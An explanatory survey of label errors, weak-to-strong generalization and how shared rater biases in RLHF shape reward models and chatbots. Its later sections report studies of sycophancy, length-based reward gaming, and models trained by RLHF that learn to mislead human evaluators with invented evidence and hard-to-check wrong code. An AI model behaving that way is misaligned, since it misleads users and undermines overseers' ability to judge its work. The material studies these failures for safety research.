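| 10% | 29 | 89 |
| 2% | 149 | 456 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 9,150 |

The number of labels an audit must check hardly depends on the size of the data set, so finding a common error takes little work even in a large collection. Finding a rare error by random sampling takes much more. Chance errors make the pattern harder to see. In the example with 2,200 wrong labels, a sample of 149 would contain about 30 chance errors and only three hairless cats, so it helps to remove the chance errors first.

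Checking only the examples with the highest losses saves money and works for random flips, but it can miss a systematic error entirely because the network may fit the wrong labels well. A better approach is to group the inputs by the network's internal features and check a few from every group. With 50 groups and three checks in each, the 150 trusted labels would include three hairless cats even if such cats made up only 0.1% of the data. This depends on the features placing those cats in a group of their own, as they did for the whales labelled as fish.

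Even after the error is found, adding trusted labels to the training set may do little to correct it. Xu and colleagues saw very little change when they added up to 1,000 expert labels to 50,000 from BiomedCLIP. A likely reason is that the wrong labels still outnumbered the expert ones by about 50 to 1 on the kinds of image that BiomedCLIP consistently misjudged, so each expert label would have needed about 50 times the normal weight to balance them.

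Trusted labels can help more if they replace the raters' labels at the point where the error enters. Bai and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining only the last layer on correct labels, but they did not test how few labels would be enough. If an audit identifies the trait, experts can instead relabel every input that has it. In the hairless cat example, they would check about 200 of the 10,000 photographs, if someone can find those 200.

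## Which of a weaker supervisor's errors does a stronger model copy?

A trained model labels data by a fixed rule, so its mistakes depend on the input and are never strictly random flips. They can still have the same effect as random flips, depending on whether the model that learns from the labels can reproduce them.

This question matters in AI safety because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) proposed a way to study that problem with existing models. A small model stands in for the human and labels the training data for a larger model, called the student. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. A supervisor's error is simulatable if the student can reproduce it from features it already has.

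### Small models as stand-ins for human supervisors

Burns and colleagues first train a small pretrained model on correct labels and let it label new examples. They then train a large pretrained model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its performance serves as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

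If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap. A student that matches its supervisor recovers none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every setting, but by widely varying amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Effect of a larger student |
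|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | increases |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models are close in size | decreases |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | little change |

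The language results may be inflated because the large models' pretraining data probably included similar questions. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a test with an image model pretrained without class labels. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, classified 56.6% of the photographs correctly. A classifier trained on AlexNet's labels, using the features of the much better pretrained model, reached 64.2%. Training on correct labels instead gave 74.9%, so the classifier trained on AlexNet's labels recovered about 41% of the gap.

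### Agreement with the supervisor's mistakes

With two possible answers, a student that contradicts a wrong label is right. If the supervisor's accuracy is a, and the student contradicts a share c of the wrong labels and a share d of the right ones, then

student's accuracy − a = (1 − a)·c − a·d.

For example, a supervisor with 70% accuracy mislabels 30% of inputs. A student that contradicts 40% of the wrong labels gains 12 points of accuracy, but if it also contradicts 5% of the correct labels, it loses 3.5 points. The student must therefore disagree selectively, although its training labels aren't marked as right or wrong.

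Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors on more inputs than the supervisors labeled correctly, so the students must have repeated some mistakes. But larger students repeated fewer mistakes, which is surprising because they had more capacity to fit the labels and the experimenters did not stop their training early.

When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on correct labels often rose and then fell, as in early learning. But the fall began well before the end of the first epoch, when the student had seen each example at most once. The student must therefore have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing individual wrong labels through repetition. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to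 the end, and about 10 points more than stopping according to the supervisor's labels.

Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. Like early-learning regularization, the term strengthens whatever the student already predicts, so it helps only where pretraining has made those predictions better than the labels.

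### Simulatable and random errors at equal accuracy

In these experiments, the supervisor's accuracy and the kind of mistakes it made changed together. To separate them, Burns and colleagues built a small synthetic experiment from SciQ, a set of science questions. They ran each question through a mid-sized language model and recorded the model's internal features as a list of d numbers. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only the first k numbers. The student was also a linear classifier but could use more of them. The student could therefore learn any rule a supervisor could, by giving the extra numbers zero weight.

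The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the students. Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of error:

- **Simulatable errors.** The students trained on the supervisors' actual labels. They were hardly more accurate than the supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement fell short of 100%, probably because the data were limited and training included a light penalty on large weights.
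- **Random errors.** The experimenters discarded the supervisors' labels and flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy was the same as before. The students became much more accurate than their labels.
- **A mixture.** The labels came from a supervisor with 300 features, and the experimenters flipped some of them at random. The students recovered roughly the accuracy of that supervisor without the flips. They had removed the random errors and kept the simulatable ones.

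A second experiment used full language models. Burns and colleagues started from correct labels and flipped as many as a real weak supervisor would get wrong. They chose which labels to flip in different ways: at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently correct. The gap recovered varied widely between these sets, even though all had the same error rate.

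The order of learning also depended on the type of error. With a real supervisor's errors, students often improved first and copied the errors later. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students began to copy them much sooner. Those labels were flipped in both directions, which the linear model with one trait could not learn, but a large language model evidently can learn quickly.

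In the most extreme test, the experimenters added to every question a sentence giving the supervisor's answer as someone's opinion, so the student could reproduce every label by reading it off. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. The test made the supervisor easier to imitate without changing its mistakes or the students' capability.

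### Why regression copies one error and removes the other

Linear regression shows why the two kinds of error have such different effects. Suppose the true value is y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. A supervisor that can use only x₁ does best by predicting x₁. Its error is then x₂, which has a mean square of 1.

A student with both features learns from the supervisor's labels by least squares. Weights of 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂ fit every label exactly, and with more than a handful of examples, they are the only weights that do. The student therefore copies the supervisor. More data cannot help, because the labels contain no information about the effect of x₂.

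Now suppose another supervisor gives the labels x₁ + x₂ + r, where r is random with variance 1 and independent of the features. This supervisor's mean squared error is also 1. But r is as likely to be positive as negative for every input, so its effect on the student's weights averages out, leaving each weight with an error variance of about 1/n after n examples.

| Supervisor's labels | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's, after 1,000 labels |
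|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + r | 1 | about 0.002 |
| x₁ + r | 2 | about 1.002 |

The last row corresponds to the mixture in the SciQ experiment. Random flips of two-class labels average out in much the same way if they affect fewer than half of the labels.

### Errors the student cannot represent

A student can also remove an error that is not random, provided that no setting of its parameters reproduces it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple inequality for squared error:

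student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student and the supervisor's labels. The proof treats training as a projection, which finds the function closest to the supervisor among all those the student can represent. If the truth is also among those functions, the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the misfit plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

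The theorem requires that the student can represent the truth, that it can also represent the average of any two functions it can represent, and that training finds the best fit. The theorem does not restrict the supervisor's mistakes. But if the student can represent the supervisor's whole rule, the misfit is zero and so is the guaranteed gain. In the regression example, the student fits the labels x₁ perfectly, so it gains nothing.

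Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was close to the misfit on synthetic tasks and in predicting molecular properties. When they swapped the two models, so that the one with poor features learned from the one with good features, the misfit instead matched the student's loss of accuracy. Disagreement with a supervisor is a good sign only if the student can represent the truth better than it can represent the supervisor's mistakes. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to classification, but training must then use the discrepancy between student and supervisor measured in the reverse of the usual direction.

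Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, replace the inequality with an exact account for linear students. Split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, with mean square E_in, and a remainder with mean square E_out. Let A be the mean square of whatever part of the truth the student cannot represent. For a student that projects the labels onto its features,

student's error = A + E_in

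gain over the supervisor = E_out − A.

The student copies all of E_in and none of E_out. The supervisor's accuracy measures only their sum. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

Unlabelled data cannot show whether a student will be more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai consider three independent features u, z and v, each −1 or +1, and a student that can use only u and z. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, so the student drops v. If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor was right about v and the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the supervisor was wrong about v and the student's error is 3 lower. The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student are the same in both cases, so only trusted labels can distinguish them.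 Li and Cai prove that the number of trusted labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, rather than on how many features the student has.

### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse classification using the similarity between inputs. They point out that a supervising model gives some inputs the wrong label with certainty and others the right one, so the usual models of label noise fit it badly. In their analysis, a student corrects a wrong label if the input has correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of a text, and the student gives neighbours the same answer.

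The central quantity is the expansion c. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples on which the student is right. If the set makes up a share s of all the correctly labelled examples in a class, its neighbours must include more than a share c·s of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, the theorem's bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2),

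where α is the supervisor's error rate in that class. With α = 20%, c = 0.8 and 18% disagreement, the student's error is at most 14%. With c = 0, the bound is never below α.

The theorem places two conditions on the supervisor's errors. The error rate must be below one half in every class, or in every part of a class if the analysis divides it further, and mislabelled inputs must not be cut off from correctly labelled ones. If a supervisor labels all hairless cats "dog" and no furry cat counts as a neighbour of a hairless one, the first condition holds for cats as a whole, but the second fails because c is zero.

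Lang and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared in it more often than "horrible", and negative if less often. A student that counts words can copy this rule exactly by giving weight only to those two words. A student that used features from a pretrained language model could not fit the rule as closely.

| Reviews containing the words | Rule's error | Estimated expansion | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
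|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but on balance none of those on positive reviews. Two classes are too few to establish a relationship, but the result agrees with the theorem.

### Stopping before the student has copied the supervisor

A student that can represent all of its supervisor's errors may still outperform the supervisor for part of training, if it learns the errors more slowly than the truth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer and a trained second layer. The student has many more hidden units than the supervisor. If it is trained to the end, it copies the supervisor, so it does better only if training stops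 early.

A student can have a lower error than its teacher early in training because it learns some components of the labels faster than others. Suppose the truth is a single pattern φ₁ of squared size 1, and the teacher has learned 0.9φ₁ + 0.3φ₂. The teacher's squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. If the student learns φ₁ at speed 1 and φ₂ at speed 0.01, then at t = 5 its output is about 0.894φ₁ + 0.015φ₂, and its squared error is about 0.011. If training continues, the student's error rises to the teacher's 0.10.

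Early stopping removed the teacher's error along φ₂ because the student learns φ₂ slowly, but it could not restore the missing tenth of φ₁. Medvedev and colleagues assume that the truth lies in directions the student learns fast, and their result does not help with teacher errors in those same directions, such as a systematic error tied to a conspicuous trait.

They also prove a limit on how much the student can improve on the teacher. If the teacher has found the best fit its features allow and its squared error is L, the squared size of its output is 1 − L. A student that starts from zero never produces a larger output than the teacher, so its error is at least (1 − √(1 − L))², or roughly L²/4. If the teacher's error is 0.10, for example, the student's is at least about 0.0026. The limit does not apply to a student whose pretraining gives it a better starting point than zero. It also does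 not carry over directly to classification, where only the largest output counts. In a 2025 analysis of a simplified classification model, Wu and Sahai proved that a student can succeed even when its teacher's labels are barely better than guesses.

According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing theories each rely on the student having greater capacity than the teacher, being more heavily regularized, or stopping early. None of these supplies knowledge that both the labels and the student lack. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression with many features. The student copies the teacher in the directions it learns and suppresses the teacher's random variation in the rest. A feature the teacher lacks limits the student's performance, even if the student could have learned that feature from correct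 labels.

### Errors that supervisor and student share

Pretraining can supply some of the missing knowledge, but it can also give the student the same misconceptions as its supervisor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the effect of such overlap. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

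similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right on about 90% of two-choice questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and they share about 55% of their mistakes instead of the 10% expected by chance. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each answer.

Goel and colleagues trained three student models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, using 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. The more similar the student's initial mistakes were to the supervisor's, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this relationship reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. Adjusting for those differences weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

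On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, so the students closed about 46% of the gap between supervisors and ceiling models. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it copied only about 28% of the mistakes that its pretrained knowledge could have corrected. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it also learned things from the supervisor that the ceiling model had not learned from correct labels.

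Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give a theoretical reason to prefer a student that differs from its teacher. In their regression setting, a minority of inputs has an unusual background, such as a desert behind a cow. If the minority's share is the same in the teacher's and student's training data, the student always outperforms the teacher given enough teacher labels, and it gains more if the two models represent backgrounds differently. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference and can vanish however many teacher labels are available. A student can therefore do worse when minority examples make up a larger share of its data than of its teacher's, presumably because the teacher's labels are least reliable on those examples.

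Their theory assumes that both models can represent the truth and that the teacher errs only because it has seen too few examples, so it does not cover a teacher that makes systematic errors. For cases where the gain does not appear, Liu, Dong and Lei propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This improved results on several image collections, but it would also keep any error the student had copied with confidence.

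Shared mistakes are also hard to detect with another model. Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to judge other models' answers without a reference solution, and all nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model of the same family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

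### Does greater capability make a supervisor harder or easier to imitate?

There is evidence that pretrained knowledge helps a student avoid copying its supervisor's errors. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students repeated fewer of these errors, and in experiments by Goel and colleagues, students rejected most of the errors they had the knowledge to correct. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that this can happen in a nonlinear model. The student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and gets the hard ones, which the teacher cannot capture, from its own pretraining. On this reading, a small model's mistakes are exceptions to what a large model already knows, so the large model learns the true rule more easily than the mistakes.

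The growing gap in capability that is supposed to help the student could instead eventually make it better at imitating its supervisor's errors. A post on the forum LessWrong, *weak to strong generalization* (2025), compares the student to someone who learns from a textbook full of typing errors. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn the errors and ends up with something close to the corrected text. A sufficiently capable reader with enough pages could learn how the typist makes mistakes and predict those too. Such imitation may require a student much stronger than its supervisor, just as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to emulate it faithfully.

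Burns and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation of their own experiments. Their students had probably not learned to represent the quirks of a small language model, whereas future models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The gain almost disappeared when the supervisor's answer appeared in the question, which shows how much it depends on the supervisor being hard to imitate. In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap, which is consistent with this explanation, although Burns and colleagues did not establish that easier imitation was the cause.

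Both readings are compatible with the regression example. Greater capability helps when it makes the true rule easier to learn and harms when it makes the supervisor's rule easier to learn. Small models' errors on a limited number of examples mainly test the first effect. Models may also be losing the differences that make them useful to one another. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The comparison covers models available by early 2025 and does not explain the trend.

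The LessWrong post suggests limiting the total influence of the supervisor's labels, so that each additional label counts for less and the student never has enough evidence to learn to mimic the supervisor perfectly. Like early stopping, this would protect the student from errors that take many labels to learn, but not from an error it can pick up from the first few hundred.

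## What happens when human raters share the same bias?

Developers of chatbots collect much of their human feedback by asking raters to pick the better of two responses to the same request. Each choice is a label, and it can be wrong by accident or because of a bias that other raters share, such as a preference for long or flattering responses. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to these choices and then train the chatbot to score well on it. A shared bias therefore passes through two stages of training, and the second can make it much stronger.

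### From comparisons to a reward

The second model is called a reward model. It gives each response a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of two responses A and B into a probability that a rater picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability P of 50%, a lead of 1.0 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.0 gives 88%. Training minimizes −log P for the choices raters made, which is ordinary two-class cross-entropy.

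Suppose that raters follow this formula, but judge each response by its true quality q plus a bonus b if it has a certain trait. If they pick A over B with probability P and the reward model predicts p, the expected loss on that pair is −P log p − (1 − P) log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = P. As the number of comparisons grows, the difference between the two scores from a flexible enough model therefore approaches the difference in q + b, which is the raters' biased judgement. The reward model can't separate q from b using the comparisons, for the same reason that no learner could tell the two worlds with identical labels apart.

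Suppose a correct answer is better than a wrong one by 1.0, but raters add 1.5 to the wrong one because it flatters the user. They then favor the wrong answer by 0.5 and choose it 62% of the time.

Developers then train the language model, or policy, to earn a high reward. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting distribution, and the best solution is

new probability ∝ starting probability · e^(reward / penalty strength).

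With a penalty strength of 0.25 and a policy that starts evenly split between the two answers, the odds in favour of the wrong answer become e^(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4 to 1, so the policy gives the wrong answer 88% of the time. Random errors by the same raters would have a very different effect.

| How raters choose | Raters pick the wrong answer | Lead of the correct answer in the learned reward | Policy gives the wrong answer |
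|---|---|---|---|
| By quality alone | 27% | 1.0 | 2% |
| By quality, with 30% of choices flipped at random | 41% | 0.37 | 18% |
| By quality plus a bonus of 1.5 for the wrong answer | 62% | −0.5 | 88% |

Random flips shrink the correct answer's lead but leave it positive, so training still moves the policy towards the correct answer. The bonus makes the lead negative, so training moves the policy towards the wrong answer. A weaker penalty makes this worse, and at a strength of 0.1 the policy gives the wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Starting with a good policy helps a great deal. If the policy initially gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, training with a penalty of 0.25 raises that to only about 7%.

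### Errors that a vote cannot remove

The usual defence against unreliable raters is to ask several and take a majority vote. If five raters each err 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 16.3% of the time. If they all err on the same comparisons, the majority is wrong 30% of the time. Real panels probably lie between these extremes. In the middle column below, all raters make the same mistake on 10% of comparisons and err independently on the rest, with each rater still wrong 30% of the time overall.

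| Raters per comparison | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 16.9% | 30% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 10.1% | 30% |

With five raters, partly shared errors look almost the same as independent ones. The difference appears only in large panels, where voting removes nearly all the independent errors but leaves the shared 10%. So if a small panel is more accurate than its individual members, that is little evidence that its remaining errors are random.

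### Flattery in preference data

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters reward it, using 15,000 comparisons from a data set that the AI company Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from those features. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, similar to a much larger preference model. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, but its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

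In a second test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a bare correction and generated both a correction with an explanation and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, scored the agreeing response above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowd workers also judged each pair of agreeing responses and explained corrections. They mostly chose the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. These workers did not necessarily hold the misconception and could not look anything up, so the result shows how well non-experts can tell a persuasive answer from a true one.

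Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's judgements matched people's about 92% of the time in checks on 398 examples. They applied the model to three collections of human preferences.

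| Collection and raters | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowd workers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, visitors to a website that compares chatbots | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps are small, and often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, they were about 14 points in the first two collections. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, they were 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So it is too simple to say that raters like flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even appropriate choices can teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded. Agreement is then a spurious feature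 of correctly labelled data, and the model may agree with false claims too.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases a bias of this size. For a request that contains a false belief, they measure bias as the log-odds that raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. They prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when this measure is positive. In that case, a small amount of optimization makes the policy agree more.

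Whether the learned reward favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds across pairs, not on the number of pairs in which raters favour agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because that response is absurd. The log-odds are +0.41 in the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, which average about −0.1. The learned reward then slightly favours correction, although raters favour agreement in most pairs. Strong optimization can change the result again, because the result then depends increasingly on the few responses with the highest rewards.

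To see how common a positive bias is, Shapira and colleagues added a hint to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then used best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the share of agreeing answers rose on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

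This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 preference model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. If the reward is higher for correction on most questions, the average can improve even as answers to the rest get worse.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example with the flattering answer, subtracting 0.5 returns the policy to its even split but does not make it favour the correct answer. Restoring the correct answer's true lead of 1.0 would take a penalty equal to the full bonus of 1.5, so developers would have to know the bonus's size. With either penalty, they also need to know which beliefs are false.

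### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented trait of this kind. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and then language models on three sets of comparisons. Only one of the sets came from human raters hired for the purpose.

| Source of the comparisons | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after training | Gain in reward not due to length |
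|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack, votes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD, responses written by a model told to be helpful or unhelpful | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

A token is a word or part of a word. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, a slight preference for longer responses led to answers more than twice as long, and almost none of the gain in reward remained once they controlled for length. They also trained models with a reward that measured only length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred these to the untrained model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for models trained with the full reward.

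Longer answers can be better because they contain more information, so only part of raters' preference for them is an error. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest bias in human choices. Chosen responses were slightly longer on average, while markers of politeness were about equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

Removing the bias afterwards is difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the same balancing left the correlation at 0.62. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics problems and that newer ones can overcorrect and penalize them. *Reward Bias Substitution*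 (2026) reports that correcting one bias tends to shift training pressure to other biases.

### Persuasive answers that are no more correct

Length and agreement are traits that a developer can measure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the trait was whatever made a wrong answer convincing. The model had two tasks: answering questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and arguing for its answers, and writing computer programs. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 answers from before training and 250 from after. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten.

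| Task and reward | Rise in answers that people approved | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct, but the trained models invented or selected evidence more convincingly and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the programmers thought of. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless.

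When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more correct and their errors misled people far less often, so the imperfect rewards probably caused the problem. For the reading task, those rewards came from a different group of people, who had earlier rated other models' answers. The models had picked up on weaknesses that both groups shared, so using new judges did not expose the problem.

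### Which bias does a reward model learn first?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns final results. Sharma et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. analysed choices that raters had already made. Shapira et al. scored responses with finished reward models, and Wen et al. compared language models before and after training. Some experiments tracked sycophancy while a policy trained against a fixed reward, but they do not show what the reward model had learned first.

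In theory, training can pick up a shared bias from the first step. All scores are equal at that point, and each comparison pushes the reward towards the features of the chosen response and away from those of the rejected one. A trait that chosen responses have more often therefore gains weight immediately, as a spurious feature does in a classifier. If the longer response wins 55.7% of comparisons, the net push towards length is 0.557 − 0.443, or 11% of the push from a trait that decides every comparison. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) credits Moya and colleagues with proving that this early effect occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. They also showed that a trait can gain weight later through its correlation with real quality, even if chosen and rejected responses have it equally often.

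The closest measurement in a reward model comes from Singhal and colleagues. After every epoch, they recorded how much higher the model scored the chosen response than the rejected one in each training pair, then averaged this margin over all epochs except the first. Most pairs had an average near zero. The pairs with a large positive average were mainly those in which raters had chosen the longer response, and most of the model's confident mistakes were on pairs in which they had chosen the shorter one. Length was therefore easy for the model to learn, but because the average leaves out the first epoch, it cannot show whether the model learned length before quality.

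*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available language models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They mostly kept a correct answer when the user merely objected to it. Every version with further training gave up its answers more often, including versions that had learned from example responses but not yet from preferences. Biased preference comparisons therefore cannot be the only source of sycophancy.

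None of these studies tracks whether a reward model first learns to follow quality or a shared bias on pairs where the two conflict. A simple experiment would be to save the reward model at many points during its first epoch and test each version on pairs of a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

### Ratings that shift without changing the winner

*Beyond Binary Preferences* looks like a counterexample, because systematic shifts in ratings did little harm. Raters in its data scored how much better or worse one response was than another, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The paper shifted some or all of these ratings by one level. With every rating shifted, the reward model scored 0.846 on a standard test of reward models, against 0.843 with the original ratings. Replacing half of the original ratings with random ones lowered the score to 0.757, and replacing all of them lowered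 it to 0.532, close to chance.

But the shift was much milder than a shared bias. Each rating moved up or down with equal probability, so the changes cancelled out on average. They also never reversed a preference, because a rating of +1 could become 0 or +2 but not −1. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can tolerate imprecise ratings of preference strength.

If raters all tend to call slight preferences strong, the bias could be just as harmless, because the model's learned thresholds can shift to compensate. The thresholds can't correct for a shared bias toward longer responses, because it affects only pairs whose responses differ in length.

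### Changing the raters

A more varied group of raters helps if its members have different biases. Suppose only half of the raters in the flattering-answer example give the bonus of 1.5, and the others judge by quality alone. Together they choose the wrong answer 45% of the time, so the learned reward is higher for the correct answer, and the policy gives the wrong one 29% of the time instead of 88%. The correct answer has the higher learned reward until about 65% of the raters share the bias.

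Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, had by far the smallest preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues see this as a reason to use representative groups of raters. But Community Alignment's raters also chose among four responses instead of two, and their instructions focused more on values, so their diversity may not explain the difference.

Shapira and colleagues suggest having different people write the requests and rate the responses, since people who hold a false belief may reward responses that confirm it. They have not tested this. Chatbot Arena, where users rate responses to their own requests, had the largest gap for invalid moral claims, but its overall gap was smaller than HH-RLHF's. In Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment, independent raters still sometimes chose the persuasive falsehood.

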